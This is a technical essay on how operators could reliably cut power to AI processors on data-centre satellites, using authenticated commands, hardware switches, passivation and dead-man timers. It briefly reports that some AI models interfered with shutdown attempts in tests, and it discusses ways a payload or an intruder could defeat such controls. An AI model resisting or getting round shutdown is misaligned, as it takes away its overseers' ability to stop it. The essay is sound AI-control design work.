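The largest known case of someone disabling satellite equipment by command involved no forged commands. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder disabled tens of thousands of modems used by customers of KA-SAT, Viasat's geostationary satellite that provides internet access across Europe.

Viasat published an account of the attack five weeks later. The intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN device, which staff used to connect to the network from outside, and from there reached the part of the network that managed the modems. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite's former owner, Eutelsat, was still running the affected section for Viasat.

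At about 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. While engineers were dealing with this, the intruder used the management system to send commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory. Soon after 04:00, modems across Europe started to drop off the network and did not reconnect.

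Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost their connection, along with tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the wind turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines, which kept generating power. Viasat found no damage to the satellite or its ground stations. In May 2022, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia.

The modems accepted the commands because they were ordinary management commands from the system that normally sent them. Message authentication codes would not have helped if that system had added them automatically. The Aerospace Corporation's list of credentials that attackers look for includes passwords for control centres and VPNs as well as the keys and counters of the command link itself.

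A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat found it quicker to send out new ones, and had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Nobody could do either for a satellite, so if an intruder overwrote an orbital data centre's start-up software in the same way, the operator could recover only if the satellite carried a protected copy of the software and still accepted commands.

An operator can limit the damage from malicious commands by having the satellites, rather than the control centre, enforce the rules for dangerous ones. A satellite might cut the payload's power as soon as it receives the order, but wait a day before obeying an order to erase its start-up software, and report the pending order in its telemetry. The delay would give the operator time to cancel a malicious order, although it would also hold up a genuine one.

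### When the satellite rejects its own operator

A satellite that checks commands properly can still lock out the people who own it. CCSDS describes three emergencies in which this might happen.

In one of them, the satellite is tumbling or its transmitter has failed, so the operator has to send commands without seeing any response. The two counters then easily stop matching. If each of the 150,000 or more commands Intelsat sent to Galaxy 15 had carried the next number in a sequence, and the satellite had allowed a gap of up to 100, Intelsat's counter would have ended up far outside the allowed range. Intelsat could have set its counter back, but without telemetry an operator may not know how far.

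Radiation or a malfunction might also corrupt the memory that holds the keys. The satellite could then no longer calculate the right code for any command, including one to load new keys.

The counters can also get out of sync while the satellite is otherwise working normally. For instance, a control centre might restore its software from an old backup and start reusing numbers that the satellite has already accepted. The satellite would then treat each new command as a replay.

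A complete loss of power, like the one that rescued Galaxy 15, makes a lockout more likely. If a satellite keeps its counter or keys in memory that needs constant power, the power loss that lets the receiver restart also erases the information needed to verify the operator's commands.

Nobody has published a count of satellites lost because authentication locked out their operators. But space agencies consider the risk serious enough that their engineers often ask for a "clear mode", which turns authentication off.

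### Backup keys and recovery modes

In clear mode, a satellite accepts commands sent without a key. This makes failed shutdowns less likely, because the operator can still command the satellite if no key works, but it also lets anyone else command it. CCSDS advises against clear mode, but accepts that losing the command link may be a greater risk to a civilian mission than an attack. Either a command from the ground or the satellite's own fault detection can turn it on. Automatic activation is riskier, because someone who jams the operator's commands for long enough might trigger it. NASA's rule on backup links doesn't allow unauthenticated commands if the mission's main link is encrypted.

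CCSDS prefers a set of backup keys, with their own counter, that the operator uses only in an emergency. The satellite stores these keys separately from the everyday keys, in memory that survives a power loss and that no command can erase or change. If the everyday keys or counter fail, the operator repairs them by sending a command authenticated with the backup keys.

This protects against lockouts almost as well as clear mode does, and protects far better against outsiders. But the operator can't cancel the backup keys, so a thief who copied them would have access for the rest of the satellite's life. The operator therefore has to keep the ground copies offline and well guarded, but still accessible in an emergency.

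Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what a backup key can do. The CCSDS format allows different keys for different destinations on board, so one key could work only for the circuit that cuts the payload's power. A thief who stole that key could stop the computing but could not restart it, move the satellite or erase anything. The operator could turn the payload back on with another key, though the thief could turn it off again. Each satellite would need its own shutdown key, or a single theft could stop the whole fleet.

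### Approval by several key holders

An operator can also require several people to approve a command. Each holds a separate key, and the satellite acts only if enough of them have signed. Cryptographic methods let any three out of five people, for example, produce one ordinary signature together, so requiring more approvals need not make the command longer.

The number of key holders who must sign a shutdown command affects both the risk that a real shutdown fails and the risk that a forged one succeeds. Suppose that each key holder has a 95% chance of responding to an emergency in time, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen over the satellite's life, and that all these events are independent.

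| Signatures needed | Genuine order fails | Thief can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | almost never |

Requiring every key holder to approve a command prevents forgery but often blocks genuine orders. Letting any one of them act alone avoids this problem but makes forgery easier. Requiring any three of five keys reduces both problems compared with a single key, because two holders can be absent and a thief still needs three keys.

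The real figures would be worse, since the events are not independent. One flaw in the signing software could expose all five keys, and a regional power cut could make several people unreachable at once. The satellite also has to check the signatures itself. If the control centre collects three approvals and then sends the command under a single key, an intruder with the kind of access the KA-SAT attacker had can skip the approvals.

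ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, protects the system's master key by requiring at least three of seven key holders to come to a secure site before anyone can use it. In February 2020, a ceremony for using the key in California took place four days late because the lock on a safe had jammed, and all the key holders depended on that lock. The delay did no harm because ICANN holds these ceremonies well in advance, but a four-day delay in stopping a dangerous computation could matter a great deal.

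Approval by several people therefore suits irreversible commands that can wait, such as erasing the start-up software or starting the descent from orbit. It also suits a restart after an emergency stop, where delay only prolongs the outage. For the stop itself, an operator could give five people in different places each a key that can only cut the payload's power. On the figures above, there would be a 5% chance over the satellite's life that somebody steals one of the keys and causes an outage, but someone would almost always be available to send a genuine stop order.

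## Cutting power on board and keeping it off

Once a satellite has accepted a shutdown command as genuine, something on board has to open a switch. Software on the flight computer can interpret the command and open the switch, or a simple circuit can turn the command into an electrical pulse that operates the switch directly.

### From the decoder to the switch

On the software route, the decoder passes the command to the flight computer. Software there checks the command, identifies the equipment concerned and signals the power unit to open the switch. Operators send most commands this way because software can run long sequences, wait until a set time and report the result. But the command fails if the flight computer is stuck in a reboot or running software that an intruder has altered.

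On the hardware route, which involves no software, the decoder sends the command to a circuit called a command pulse distribution unit. The command specifies an output wire and a pulse length, and the unit sends that pulse down that wire. A high-power pulse can operate a relay, a switch moved by an electromagnet, according to *Pulsed Command Interfaces and High Power Command (HPC) interface*, from the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA also describes a chip design that combines the decoder and the pulse unit in one module.

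The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and industry write common standards, calls commands "essential" if they bypass the software. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) requires independent, duplicated hardware for these commands, which in practice means at least two decoders. Its examples include resetting the flight computer and turning the transmitter on or off, but not cutting the payload's power. For payloads, ECSS requires a command that puts them into a safe state, but the payload's own computer may carry it out. That is reasonable for a camera, but for AI processors, designers would have to make cutting the payload's power an essential command themselves.

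### The switch that feeds the processors

European satellites commonly power each piece of equipment through a latching current limiter, a transistor switch that doubles as a circuit breaker. If the equipment draws too much current, the limiter holds the current at a ceiling for a few milliseconds, then disconnects and stays off ("latching"). The standard for these devices, ECSS (2016), defines classes of up to 10 amps at 28 or 50 volts. The largest 50-volt limiter holds the current at between 11 and 14 amps and disconnects after 1.5 to 3 milliseconds. It must also accept on and off commands.

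These switches are small for a data centre. Ten amps at 50 volts is 500 watts, so a 120-kilowatt payload would need 240 of them. Raising the voltage to 300 would reduce the total current from 2,400 amps to 400, but the designer would then need switches outside the standard's classes. If each of the 240 switches supplies its own group of processors and one sticks closed, only that group keeps running, whereas a single large switch stuck closed would leave the whole payload on.

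Satellite designers have worried more about equipment that won't turn on than about equipment that won't turn off. ECSS gives a typical failure rate of at most 20 per billion hours for a limiter becoming unable to switch on. At that rate, a limiter has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing this way over five years, and a set of 240 has a 19% chance of at least one such failure. If a limiter sticks closed, ECSS allows the designer to accept the fault, provided the satellite has enough power to keep supplying the unwanted load. For an AI payload, that would mean accepting a failed shutdown. The standard also describes a better option, a second switch in series that the operator can open with a separate command or through a separate path.

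Limiters also differ in what they do when power returns after a blackout. An ordinary one should start off. A retriggerable one always starts on, and if it trips, it keeps trying to reconnect, normally at intervals of at least 20 seconds. This type suits equipment that must never stay off, such as the receiver and decoder. It might have saved IMAGE, which probably stopped transmitting because a breaker tripped and stayed open. AI processors should have the ordinary type, and the flight software must not turn them on automatically, so that they stay off after a blackout until somebody turns them on.

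### Keeping the payload away from its own switch

The payload computer must have no influence over the switch that cuts its power. The computer may have crashed, or an intruder may be running it. Palisade Research has also found in tests that some AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down. The platform should be able to cut the power in all these cases without help from the payload's software.

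Placing the switch outside the AI payload isn't enough to keep it off. ECSS requires that procedures stored on board be able to send any command that the ground can send. This helps with fault recovery, but if the payload could load such a procedure into the flight computer, it could turn itself back on. Some connection between the two computers is hard to avoid, since the payload has to report its temperature and may need to request a change in cooling. Designers can limit the payload to a short list of harmless requests. They can also design the switch so that, after an emergency stop, only a ground command sent through the hardware decoder can close it. As a precedent, ECSS forbids automatic procedures from disabling the restart function of retriggerable limiters on essential equipment.

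The readings that show whether the processors are off should also come from outside the payload. ECSS requires switch states to be measured directly and every unit that consumes power to have a current sensor. Limiters must measure current to within 4% of full scale, and the scale must reach the highest current they let through, which is 14 amps for the largest. On a 500-watt line, the error could be about 28 watts. On a single 120-kilowatt line with the same proportional error, it could be nearly 7 kilowatts, enough to hide several working processors.

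Finally, the payload must have no battery of its own. With one, the processors could keep running for a while after the platform disconnected them, and the platform's sensors would show no current.

### Why satellites explode

Opening the payload's switch leaves the rest of the satellite working, so another command can restart the processors. Passivation, the established way to shut a satellite down for good, permanently removes or isolates its stored energy and its means of recharging. Space agencies introduced it to stop abandoned satellites and rocket stages from exploding and scattering debris.

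ESA (2026) counts 661 confirmed break-ups in orbit from the start of the space age to the end of 2025 and divides them by cause as follows.

| Cause | Share since the start of the space age | Share in the last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion, such as leftover fuel | 27.5% | 43.3% |
| Unknown | 27.5% | 22.2% |
| Anomalous: pieces come off a largely intact object | 19.5% | 13.3% |
| Deliberate | 8.8% | 2.2% |
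| Electrical, mostly batteries | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Aerodynamic forces | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Other design flaws | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Collisions and suspected small impacts | 3.4% | 6.7% |

Propulsion and electrical faults, the main targets of passivation, caused about half of the break-ups in the last ten years. Passivation could not have prevented all of these, since some upper stages of China's Long March 6A rocket broke up soon after launch. But rocket makers think well of it. Leftover fuel destroyed several second stages of the American Delta rocket until operators began burning it off in 1981, and Europe introduced passivation on its Ariane rocket in 1990 after similar explosions.

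Batteries cause fewer break-ups, but they matter more here because a satellite that can recharge its battery can also run its computer. The best-known cases are American weather satellites of the military DMSP and civilian NOAA series, which shared a basic design. DMSP-F13 broke up in February 2015, after almost 20 years in orbit. Its power system had suddenly heated up beforehand, and US Air Force investigators suspected that damaged wiring had short-circuited the battery charger. NOAA-16 broke up that November, 17 months after its operator retired it.

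No lithium-ion battery, the type most new satellites carry, had exploded in orbit by October 2024, according to *Electrical Passivation Needs for Zero Debris* (Álvarez, 2024). Álvarez, an ESA engineer, still considers these batteries a risk because an overcharged cell exploded on the ground despite its built-in safety device. A battery is more likely to explode when it is highly charged, according to ESA's *Electrical Passivation*, which describes a project that ran from 2018 to 2023. A retired satellite with its solar panels still connected can keep its battery full for years while the parts that prevent overcharging wear out.

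### Passivation step by step

Passivation usually begins with the fuel, after the satellite has finished its last manoeuvre. The satellite burns the remaining fuel or vents it into space, along with the gas that pressurises the tanks. Electric engines often use a gas such as argon or xenon, stored under high pressure, so these tanks have to be emptied too. Escaping gas pushes on the satellite like a weak thruster. In its debris requirements, ESA (2023) prefers methods that don't make the satellite turn, since a tumbling satellite may lose contact before the operator can finish passivating it.

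The operator then stops the solar panels from charging the battery by disconnecting or short-circuiting them. Short-circuiting a solar panel is less dangerous than it sounds because the amount of sunlight limits the current, and joining the panel's two terminals with a wire reduces the voltage between them almost to zero. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so the panel delivers hardly any power.

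Most satellites cut power using parts they already have for other purposes, according to Álvarez. Older designs open the relay that connects the battery, while others use the transistors that regulate the panels' output. The shutdown is more likely to work if it acts on several circuits at once. Adding relays that short-circuit the panels makes it even more robust. Ideally, these relays sit outside the main power path, where a fault would do less harm during the mission. ESA's *Spacecraft electrical passivation Overview* ranks both disconnection and short-circuiting by relay among the most promising methods, and suggests also spinning the satellite in particular cases.

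The last step is to drain the battery. A resistor can turn the remaining charge into heat at a controlled rate. Alternatively, the satellite's normal equipment can run the battery down as far as possible. A switch then isolates the battery, and the remaining charge slowly leaks away. The receiver, decoder and relays all need electricity, so the operator has to send every command and check the results before the battery is empty.

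Engineers have to choose between imperfect switches. Relays that can handle high power are large and heavy, switch large currents poorly, and are sensitive to shock and magnetic fields. Transistors are smaller, but radiation and repeated heating and cooling wear them out, so they are least reliable at the end of the mission, when they are needed for passivation. Álvarez concludes that no single solution suits every spacecraft.

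### A command that kills the satellite

Passivation conflicts with nearly everything else engineers want from a power system. They design the system to survive any single failure. If the satellite loses all power, it is supposed to restart by itself and store enough energy to reach a safe mode. Passivation has to disable all of these protections on command. The European operability standard, published by ECSS, contains the same conflict. It requires that no command permanently end the operator's ability to send commands, but also that the operator be able to deactivate the satellite completely at the end of its life.

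Accidental activation is a reasonable fear. According to ESA, the Soviet Union's Oko missile-warning satellites carried explosive charges to destroy them if they malfunctioned, but the mechanism that controlled the charges was reportedly unreliable. ESA lists the resulting break-ups as accidents.

The usual protection is to require two commands. The first, "arm", connects power to the circuit that will carry out the action, and the second, "fire", triggers it. ECSS requires at least two separate actions for any function that could permanently damage the mission if used at the wrong time. This makes accidental passivation much less likely but gives a genuine order more ways to fail. Adding inhibits, which are independent barriers such as an extra open switch, has the same two effects.

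Myllymäki and Kuitunen (2021), in *Evolution of Concept for Passivation of Spacecraft Power Subsystem*, show what this requires in a real design. Their company, RUAG Space, designed a unit that short-circuits 12 solar panel sections, each producing 5 amps at up to 150 volts, for a total of up to 9 kilowatts. The design went through three versions.

| Version | Relays | Protective transistors | Separate arming step | Mass |
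|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most redundant | 18 | 12 | Yes | 3.9 kg |
| Less complex | 14 | None | Yes | 3.0 kg |
| Simplest | 6 | None | No | 1.5 kg |

In the most redundant version, transistors protect the relay contacts from electrical arcs that can weld them together. The second version saves weight by leaving out the transistors, but it can short-circuit the panels only when they are below 28 volts. In the simplest version, the engineers also removed the arming step and wired the relays so that no single command could activate the unit. A single failure in this version can leave four of the 12 sections producing power.

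On a 120-kilowatt data-centre satellite, the same third of the supply would be 40 kilowatts, enough for dozens of AI processors. If the unit's mass grew in proportion to power, the three versions would weigh roughly 20 to 50 kilograms, or 1 to 3% of the satellite's two tonnes. One satellite could carry that, but across a million satellites the extra mass would be a strong incentive to choose the simplest version.

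The unit had to have a better than 99.99% chance of not activating before the end of the mission, while ESA's basic requirement for successful passivation is only 90%. The first figure is for a single unit and the second for the whole process, but the gap still indicates that preventing an accidental shutdown takes priority over making sure a deliberate one works. This makes sense for a satellite whose main danger after retirement is that it might explode, but not necessarily for one that might have to stop a dangerous computation.

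Engineers can also make passivation slow. SSTL, a British satellite maker, proposed isolating the battery gradually so that operators would have time to notice an accidental or malicious command and reverse it. Until then, the company had left its satellites' power systems and receivers on permanently, even when the satellites were nominally dead.

### What ESA requires and how projects are doing

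Since 2023, ESA has required every satellite and rocket stage in its projects to be capable of passivation. The operator must use this capability before the end of the spacecraft's life unless it steers the spacecraft down to a chosen area in a controlled re-entry. The design must give passivation at least a 90% chance of success, or 95% in the geostationary region and in low Earth orbits from which the spacecraft would take more than 25 years to fall naturally. These figures cover all the equipment needed to make every dangerous energy store safe. ESA prefers permanent removal of the energy, with no possibility of recharging, but also accepts proof that what remains is at a safe level.

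NASA has a similar rule. Hull and Schonberg explain that its spacecraft must have the ability and a plan either to empty their energy stores and disconnect the sources that refill them, or to reduce the energy to a safe level.

Letizia, de Courson and colleagues reported in July 2026, in *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements*, that 57% of the missions ESA contributes to were closely aligned with its principles for avoiding debris. But compliance with the requirements on passivation, and on explosions from internal causes, got worse from one project review to the next. Too few projects had reached the final review for its results to mean much.

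This is probably because an early design needs only a plausible plan, whereas a later one needs evidence about particular parts. Álvarez says this evidence is often missing. Manufacturers may not have tested a switch over enough cycles at the temperatures and radiation levels it will face, or measured how much charge a battery can safely retain. The requirements may also become stricter. Letizia and colleagues report that ESA is studying minimum success rates of 91 to 95% for different kinds of spacecraft, and aims to publish new requirements in 2030.

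These requirements apply to ESA's projects, not to SpaceX. If they applied to Starmind, the satellites planned for around 1,000 km would probably have to meet the stricter 95% requirement, because the air there is too thin to bring them down within 25 years.

Nobody knows how often passivation succeeds worldwide. ESA can use tracking data to estimate how many satellites have moved to a suitable disposal orbit, but it can't reliably tell from outside whether a satellite has emptied its tanks and battery.

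### Satellites that started up again

AMSAT-OSCAR 7, a satellite built by radio amateurs, went into orbit in November 1974 and stopped transmitting in 1981, when its battery short-circuited. The short circuit kept the satellite off for 21 years, much as deliberate passivation does. In June 2002, amateurs heard it again. The damaged battery had most likely stopped conducting, so the solar panels could power the radio directly instead of feeding the short circuit. Since then, the satellite has worked in sunlight, turned off in the Earth's shadow, and restarted when the Sun came back.

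LES-1, an experimental communications satellite that the US Air Force launched in 1965, stopped transmitting in 1967. By 2013, Phil Williams, a radio amateur in Cornwall, had picked up its signal, which wavered every few seconds as the tumbling satellite shaded its own solar panels. Its battery, too, had probably failed in a way that let sunlight power the transmitter directly.

These two satellites were simple designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and an AI processor needs much steadier power than a small radio transmitter. A payload that lost power every few seconds would never finish starting up. But a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit that still pointed at the Sun would have steady power. If it also kept the automatic recovery from total power loss that engineers normally require, it would be designed to restart.

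The required success rate of 90 or 95% applies only to carrying out passivation. In 2024, Álvarez expected ESA to ask for a separate figure for how reliably a spacecraft stays passivated. Some companies already design for this. Thales Alenia Space set its own goal of preventing any reactivation during 25 years of disposal, and RUAG chose relays to last through a 15-year mission and the 25 years after it.

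Keeping a satellite off is difficult because its switches have to hold their positions through extreme temperature swings after the heaters and cooling have stopped. A transistor that short-circuits a solar panel needs a control voltage to keep conducting. If that voltage disappears when the battery runs out, the panel can start delivering power again. A latching relay stays in position without electricity. Álvarez suggests that electronics may eventually not be enough, and that satellites may need a mechanical or chemical means of passivation.

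### Cutting off the AI processors for good

Permanently cutting power to the AI processors doesn't require passivating the whole satellite, and it would be better to wait before doing that, because the platform still has to steer the satellite down. The operator needs a way to disable only the payload's supply. This could be a transistor switch and a latching relay in series, each with its own command wire from the hardware decoder.

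The transistor would open first, stopping the processors by cutting off their current. The relay would then open with no current flowing, which avoids an arc, and would stay open even if the satellite later lost all power. If the transistor stuck closed, the relay would have to interrupt the full current alone, so it would need to be large enough to do this at least once without its contacts welding.

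At this point, the operator could still restart the processors, and so could an intruder with the right keys. To make the cut permanent, the operator has to destroy the relay's ability to close. Designers could put a fuse in the circuit that closes the relay, and require an arm command and a fire command to blow it. The operator could then stop the payload immediately, investigate, and decide later whether to blow the fuse. No software on the satellite should be able to send either command.

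The payload must not receive power by any route that bypasses the relay, such as test connectors or data cables that also carry power. The two switches in series would also need to be a relay and a transistor rather than two transistors, because years of radiation could weaken two identical transistors at the same time but would do much less damage to a relay.

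## Shutting down when no command arrives

A dead-man timer shuts down the hardware when the operator's regular permission to keep running stops arriving, so it works even if the satellite can't receive a shutdown order.

The timer is a counter that runs down to zero unless something resets it. Spacecraft have carried several kinds, most of them meant to save the mission rather than end it.

| Device | What resets it | What happens when it runs out |
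|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | Working software on board | The computer restarts |
| Command-loss timer | A valid command from the ground | The spacecraft enters a safe state and tries to restore contact |
| Galaxy 15's payload timer, added after its recovery | Specific commands from the ground | The payload turns off after 21 days, and the platform stays on |
| Fixed-life timer | Nothing | The transmitter turns off |
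| Disposal timer | Nothing, in the simplest designs | The satellite starts to come down |
| Loss-of-contact explosive charge | Contact with the ground | The satellite blows up |

### Timers that keep a mission alive

Software on a flight computer resets the watchdog timer at short intervals. If the software freezes, the resets stop and the watchdog restarts the computer. A watchdog is little help in stopping an AI payload, because processors running an unauthorised job would keep resetting it, and if they froze, it would restart them.

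A command-loss timer runs for days or weeks and resets when a valid command arrives. If it runs out, the spacecraft responds as though its receiver has failed. It may switch to backup hardware, go into a safe state, or both, according to the encyclopedia article *Command-loss timer*.

Voyager 2, a NASA probe on its way to Jupiter, switched to its backup receiver in April 1978 because controllers had neglected to send it a command for a week and its timer ran out. The main receiver was still working, and the backup had a fault that restricted it to a very narrow range of frequencies. The probe later switched back to its main receiver, which soon failed for good. A week later, the timer ran out again and returned Voyager 2 to the backup. This saved the mission, as engineers learned to adjust their transmissions to suit the faulty receiver.

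NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory designs spacecraft to respond to faults. After a fault, the spacecraft should reach a safe state in which it can still receive commands, and be able to stay there for about two weeks. It ends its stored sequence of commands and turns off non-essential equipment, including the scientific instruments. When aims conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending telemetry.

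A satellite can fly without its AI processors, so they would count as non-essential. A command-loss timer modeled on JPL's would turn them off while the rest of the satellite kept running and tried to restore contact. JPL also bars a spacecraft from resuming an interrupted sequence by itself unless the sequence is critical, and the same rule would keep the AI job from restarting by itself.

Some of JPL's other rules would weaken a shutdown timer. During a critical event, such as entering orbit around a planet, the spacecraft finishes the event before protecting itself. If an operator classed a long AI job as critical, the timer wouldn't shut the computer down until the job finished. JPL doesn't require its automatic responses to protect against sabotage or operator error. It also wants two ways to disable each response where possible, one of them through commands stored on board. This keeps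 a faulty sensor from ruining a probe's mission, but an intruder could use those commands to turn off the timer on an AI satellite.

### Explorer 7 and other fixed-life timers

A solar-powered transmitter can keep occupying its frequency long after anyone needs its signal. Explorer 7, an American scientific satellite launched on 13 October 1959, had one that might have lasted for the satellite's expected 20 years in orbit. Its designers added a timer to turn the transmitter off after one year, according to Time's *Science* column that month.

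Explorer 7's timer failed to shut off the satellite's 19.99 MHz transmitter in October 1960, Ferrell (1961) reported in *Space Electronics*, a column in the magazine *Popular Electronics*. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* database gives the end of Explorer 7's life as 24 August 1961, about ten months after the planned cut-off. Ferrell wrote that a similar timer on Explorer 11 worked, although its job was to switch the satellite to a new experimental programme.

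One success and one failure with 1950s electronics are weak evidence of how reliable a modern timer would be. But if a timer's only job comes a year after launch, a fault may go unnoticed until then, even in a modern timer. Operators could test an AI satellite's timer in orbit by deliberately withholding permission, provided the payload could restart afterwards.

A device that turns off on schedule may not stay off. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built the Air Force satellite LES-1, says the satellite shut down its transmitter in 1967 at the end of its intended life. By 2013, a radio amateur had picked up its signal.

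A timer can also begin a satellite's disposal. Prox-1, a small American satellite, went into orbit in June 2019 with a 70-metre conductive tape folded inside a thin box. About three months later, a timer released the tape without a command from the ground, and the satellite began losing altitude roughly 24 times faster than before. On an AI satellite, the timer would also have to cut the payload's power before the descent.

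The Soviet Union used a more violent form of automatic disposal. It built some satellites to explode if their re-entry did not go to plan, according to ESA. Those satellites could measure the problem that triggered the explosion, whereas the charges on its Oko missile-warning satellites were triggered when no commands arrived from the ground.

### Oko

Oko satellites watched for missile launches from the United States. Each could observe the launch sites for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost communication with ground control. The charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the designers removed them in 1983.

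NASA's specialists give a higher number. Anz-Meador's *Root Cause Classification of Breakup Events 1961-2018* reports that 18 of the first 31 satellites broke up. Ground engineers blamed all 18 break-ups on the self-destruct system reacting to an accidental loss of communication. A command from the ground could also set off the charges. *History of On-orbit Satellite Fragmentations, 16th Edition* (Anz-Meador, Opiela and Liou, 2022) also counts 18 break-ups, between 1977 and 1986.

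The higher figure is probably more accurate. Only the largest fragments in such high orbits are visible from the ground, so early counts could easily have missed some break-ups. Podvig's table lists 14 satellites as having destroyed themselves, three more than the text does.

ESA mentions reports of an unreliable control mechanism, but NASA's account suggests that it worked as intended and that its designers had chosen a bad trigger. A satellite can lose contact because of a brief radio fault, a computer error or a problem on the ground, and none of these justifies blowing it up. JPL's rules would not have allowed the design. If one faulty sensor could trigger a severe response, the rules require a second, independent detection first. They also require that a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft, except during critical events.

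The charges may have destroyed fewer healthy satellites than these totals suggest. Of the 14 in Podvig's table, seven never settled into their working orbits, so some may have been lost before the charges went off. But the charges also destroyed satellites that the Soviet Union needed. In February 1981, it had five working Oko satellites for the first time, but one of them, Cosmos 1191, blew up in May.

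Cosmos 1481, launched in July 1983, was the last Oko satellite to carry a charge. No Oko satellite launched later is known to have broken up, but nobody could remove the charges from those already in orbit. Cosmos 1278 stopped working in 1984 and exploded in December 1986, more than three years after the design had changed.

A single accident on the ground can also cut off a whole group of satellites, as happened to Oko on 10 May 2001, when a fire at the Serpukhov-15 control station ended contact with all four satellites then operating in the elongated orbits. The Russian military announced a few days later that it had regained control through other stations, but the satellites stopped manoeuvring and drifted out of position. The station did not resume operations until 20 August, and only one of the four satellites had returned to service by early 2002. If the satellites had still carried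 charges set to go off after a day or two without contact, the fire could have led to the loss of all four.

### How often to renew permission

A timer that only cuts power to the AI payload would do far less damage, because the operator could restore power once contact returned. Suppose an operator renews each satellite's permission daily, each renewal has a 1% chance of failing, and the payload turns off after three failures in a row. If the operator withdraws permission or loses contact, the payload can run for at most three more days.

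If failures are independent, the number of false shutdowns per satellite per year is roughly

(365 / T) × (1 − p) × pᵏ

where T is the number of days between renewals, p is the chance that a renewal fails, and k is the number of failures in a row that triggers a shutdown. The factor 1 − p makes each run of failures count only once. In this example, the result is 365 × 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.00036. One satellite would have a false shutdown about every 2,800 years, but a million satellites would have about 360 a year, or one a day.

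The operator can keep the three-day limit and change how often permission is renewed.

| Time between renewals | Failures in a row that trigger shutdown | False shutdowns among a million satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | about 1.2 million a year |
| 36 hours | 2 | about 24,000 a year |
| 1 day | 3 | about 360 a year |
| 12 hours | 6 | about one every 1,400 years |

On these figures, two renewals a day would almost eliminate false shutdowns without letting an unauthorised job run any longer. But this assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and real failures tend to cluster. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory spent seven hours after the launch of LES-5, another experimental communications satellite, sending commands that had no effect. Signals from its sun sensors were blocking the commands, as they did for about 17 hours at a time. During such a period, a second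 attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

To allow for this, suppose that 1% of daily renewals still fail overall, but that after each failure the next renewal has a chance q of failing too. The number of false shutdowns per satellite per year becomes

365 × 0.01 × (1 − q) × q²

If q is 1%, the fleet has the same 360 false shutdowns a year as before. If q is 10%, it has about 33,000, and if q is 50%, about 460,000. An operator therefore needs to know how long interruptions last as well as how often they happen.

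A ground outage is worse because it affects every satellite at once. If the system that sends renewals is down for three days, all million payloads turn off, however good their receivers are. If such an outage had a 1 in 2,800 chance of happening each year, it would cause as many false shutdowns on average as all the independent failures combined. If it happened once a decade, it would cause nearly 300 times as many.

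Three days is a long time for a large company's whole control system to be down, though the fire at Serpukhov-15 put that station out of action for more than three months. Shorter outages are more common. On 24 July 2025, a software failure interrupted SpaceX's Starlink network worldwide for about two and a half hours. An outage like that could have stopped every satellite that depended on the network for permission to keep running if the limit had been one hour, but it would not have mattered with a three-day limit.

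The time limit for automatic shutdown is a compromise. A three-day limit would not stop a harmful job quickly, but with a limit short enough to do so, a routine outage could shut down the whole fleet. A shorter limit would also require more frequent contact than an operator with one mid-latitude ground station could provide, since gaps between passes can last up to ten hours. A timer is therefore better as a backup to a shutdown command than as a replacement for it.

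An operator can make a fleet-wide stop less likely by sending renewals from several sites that share as little equipment and software as possible, but each extra site gives an intruder another place to obtain permission. Alternatively, the operator could give the satellites different limits, from three to ten days, so that the fleet shuts down gradually and staff have time to fix the problem. But some payloads could then run for ten days without permission.

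### How a timer can fail to run out

The payload keeps running if the clock behind the timer stops or runs slow, and may stop early if the clock jumps forward. The timer should therefore have its own clock, separate from the flight computer's. Two independent timers, either of which can cut the power, would protect against one getting stuck, but would also cause more false shutdowns.

A clock error can affect every satellite that uses the same software. NASA lost contact with its comet probe Deep Impact in August 2013 and suspected a problem with how the computer recorded time. A 32-bit counter that counts tenths of a second from 1 January 2000 reaches its maximum value after about 13.6 years, on 11 August 2013. If a fleet's timers all used such a counter, they would all fail at the same moment.

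The shutdown timer has to keep its remaining time in memory that survives a restart and a loss of power. If it instead returns to its full three days whenever the computer restarts, a satellite that restarts every two days will never turn its payload off.

The timer also fails if something keeps resetting it. An automatic program on the ground might keep renewing permission after managers had ordered a stop, because nobody entered the order into the program. An intruder in the control centre could renew permission deliberately. If any valid command reset the timer, routine instructions to adjust an antenna would keep the AI job running. The patch for Galaxy 15 avoided this by requiring specific commands.

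Renewals need the same protection against forgery and replay as other commands, and the payload's software must not be able to create them. The operator should not load many renewals in advance, since a satellite carrying a month's supply could run for a month after losing contact. Embedded off-switches would apply the same principle inside the chip, which would need cryptographic permission to keep running.

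Telemetry can reveal some of these failures. The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-IT-1*, a set of security requirements for spacecraft, lists the system clock and watchdog timer among the readings that may help operators spot malicious activity on board. A shutdown timer could usefully report the time remaining and a record of its last renewal. If an operator withheld permission and the remaining time did not fall, the operator would know that something was wrong while there was still time to send a shutdown command.

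### Which uses could tolerate a shutdown by default

A satellite that answers questions from people on Earth loses little by turning its processors off when it has no contact with the ground, because it can't deliver the answers anyway. It loses more if only the renewal system has failed and customers can still reach the satellite. Sending renewals over the same link as customers' traffic would make this less likely, but an intruder who controlled that link could then block the renewals and shut the payload down.

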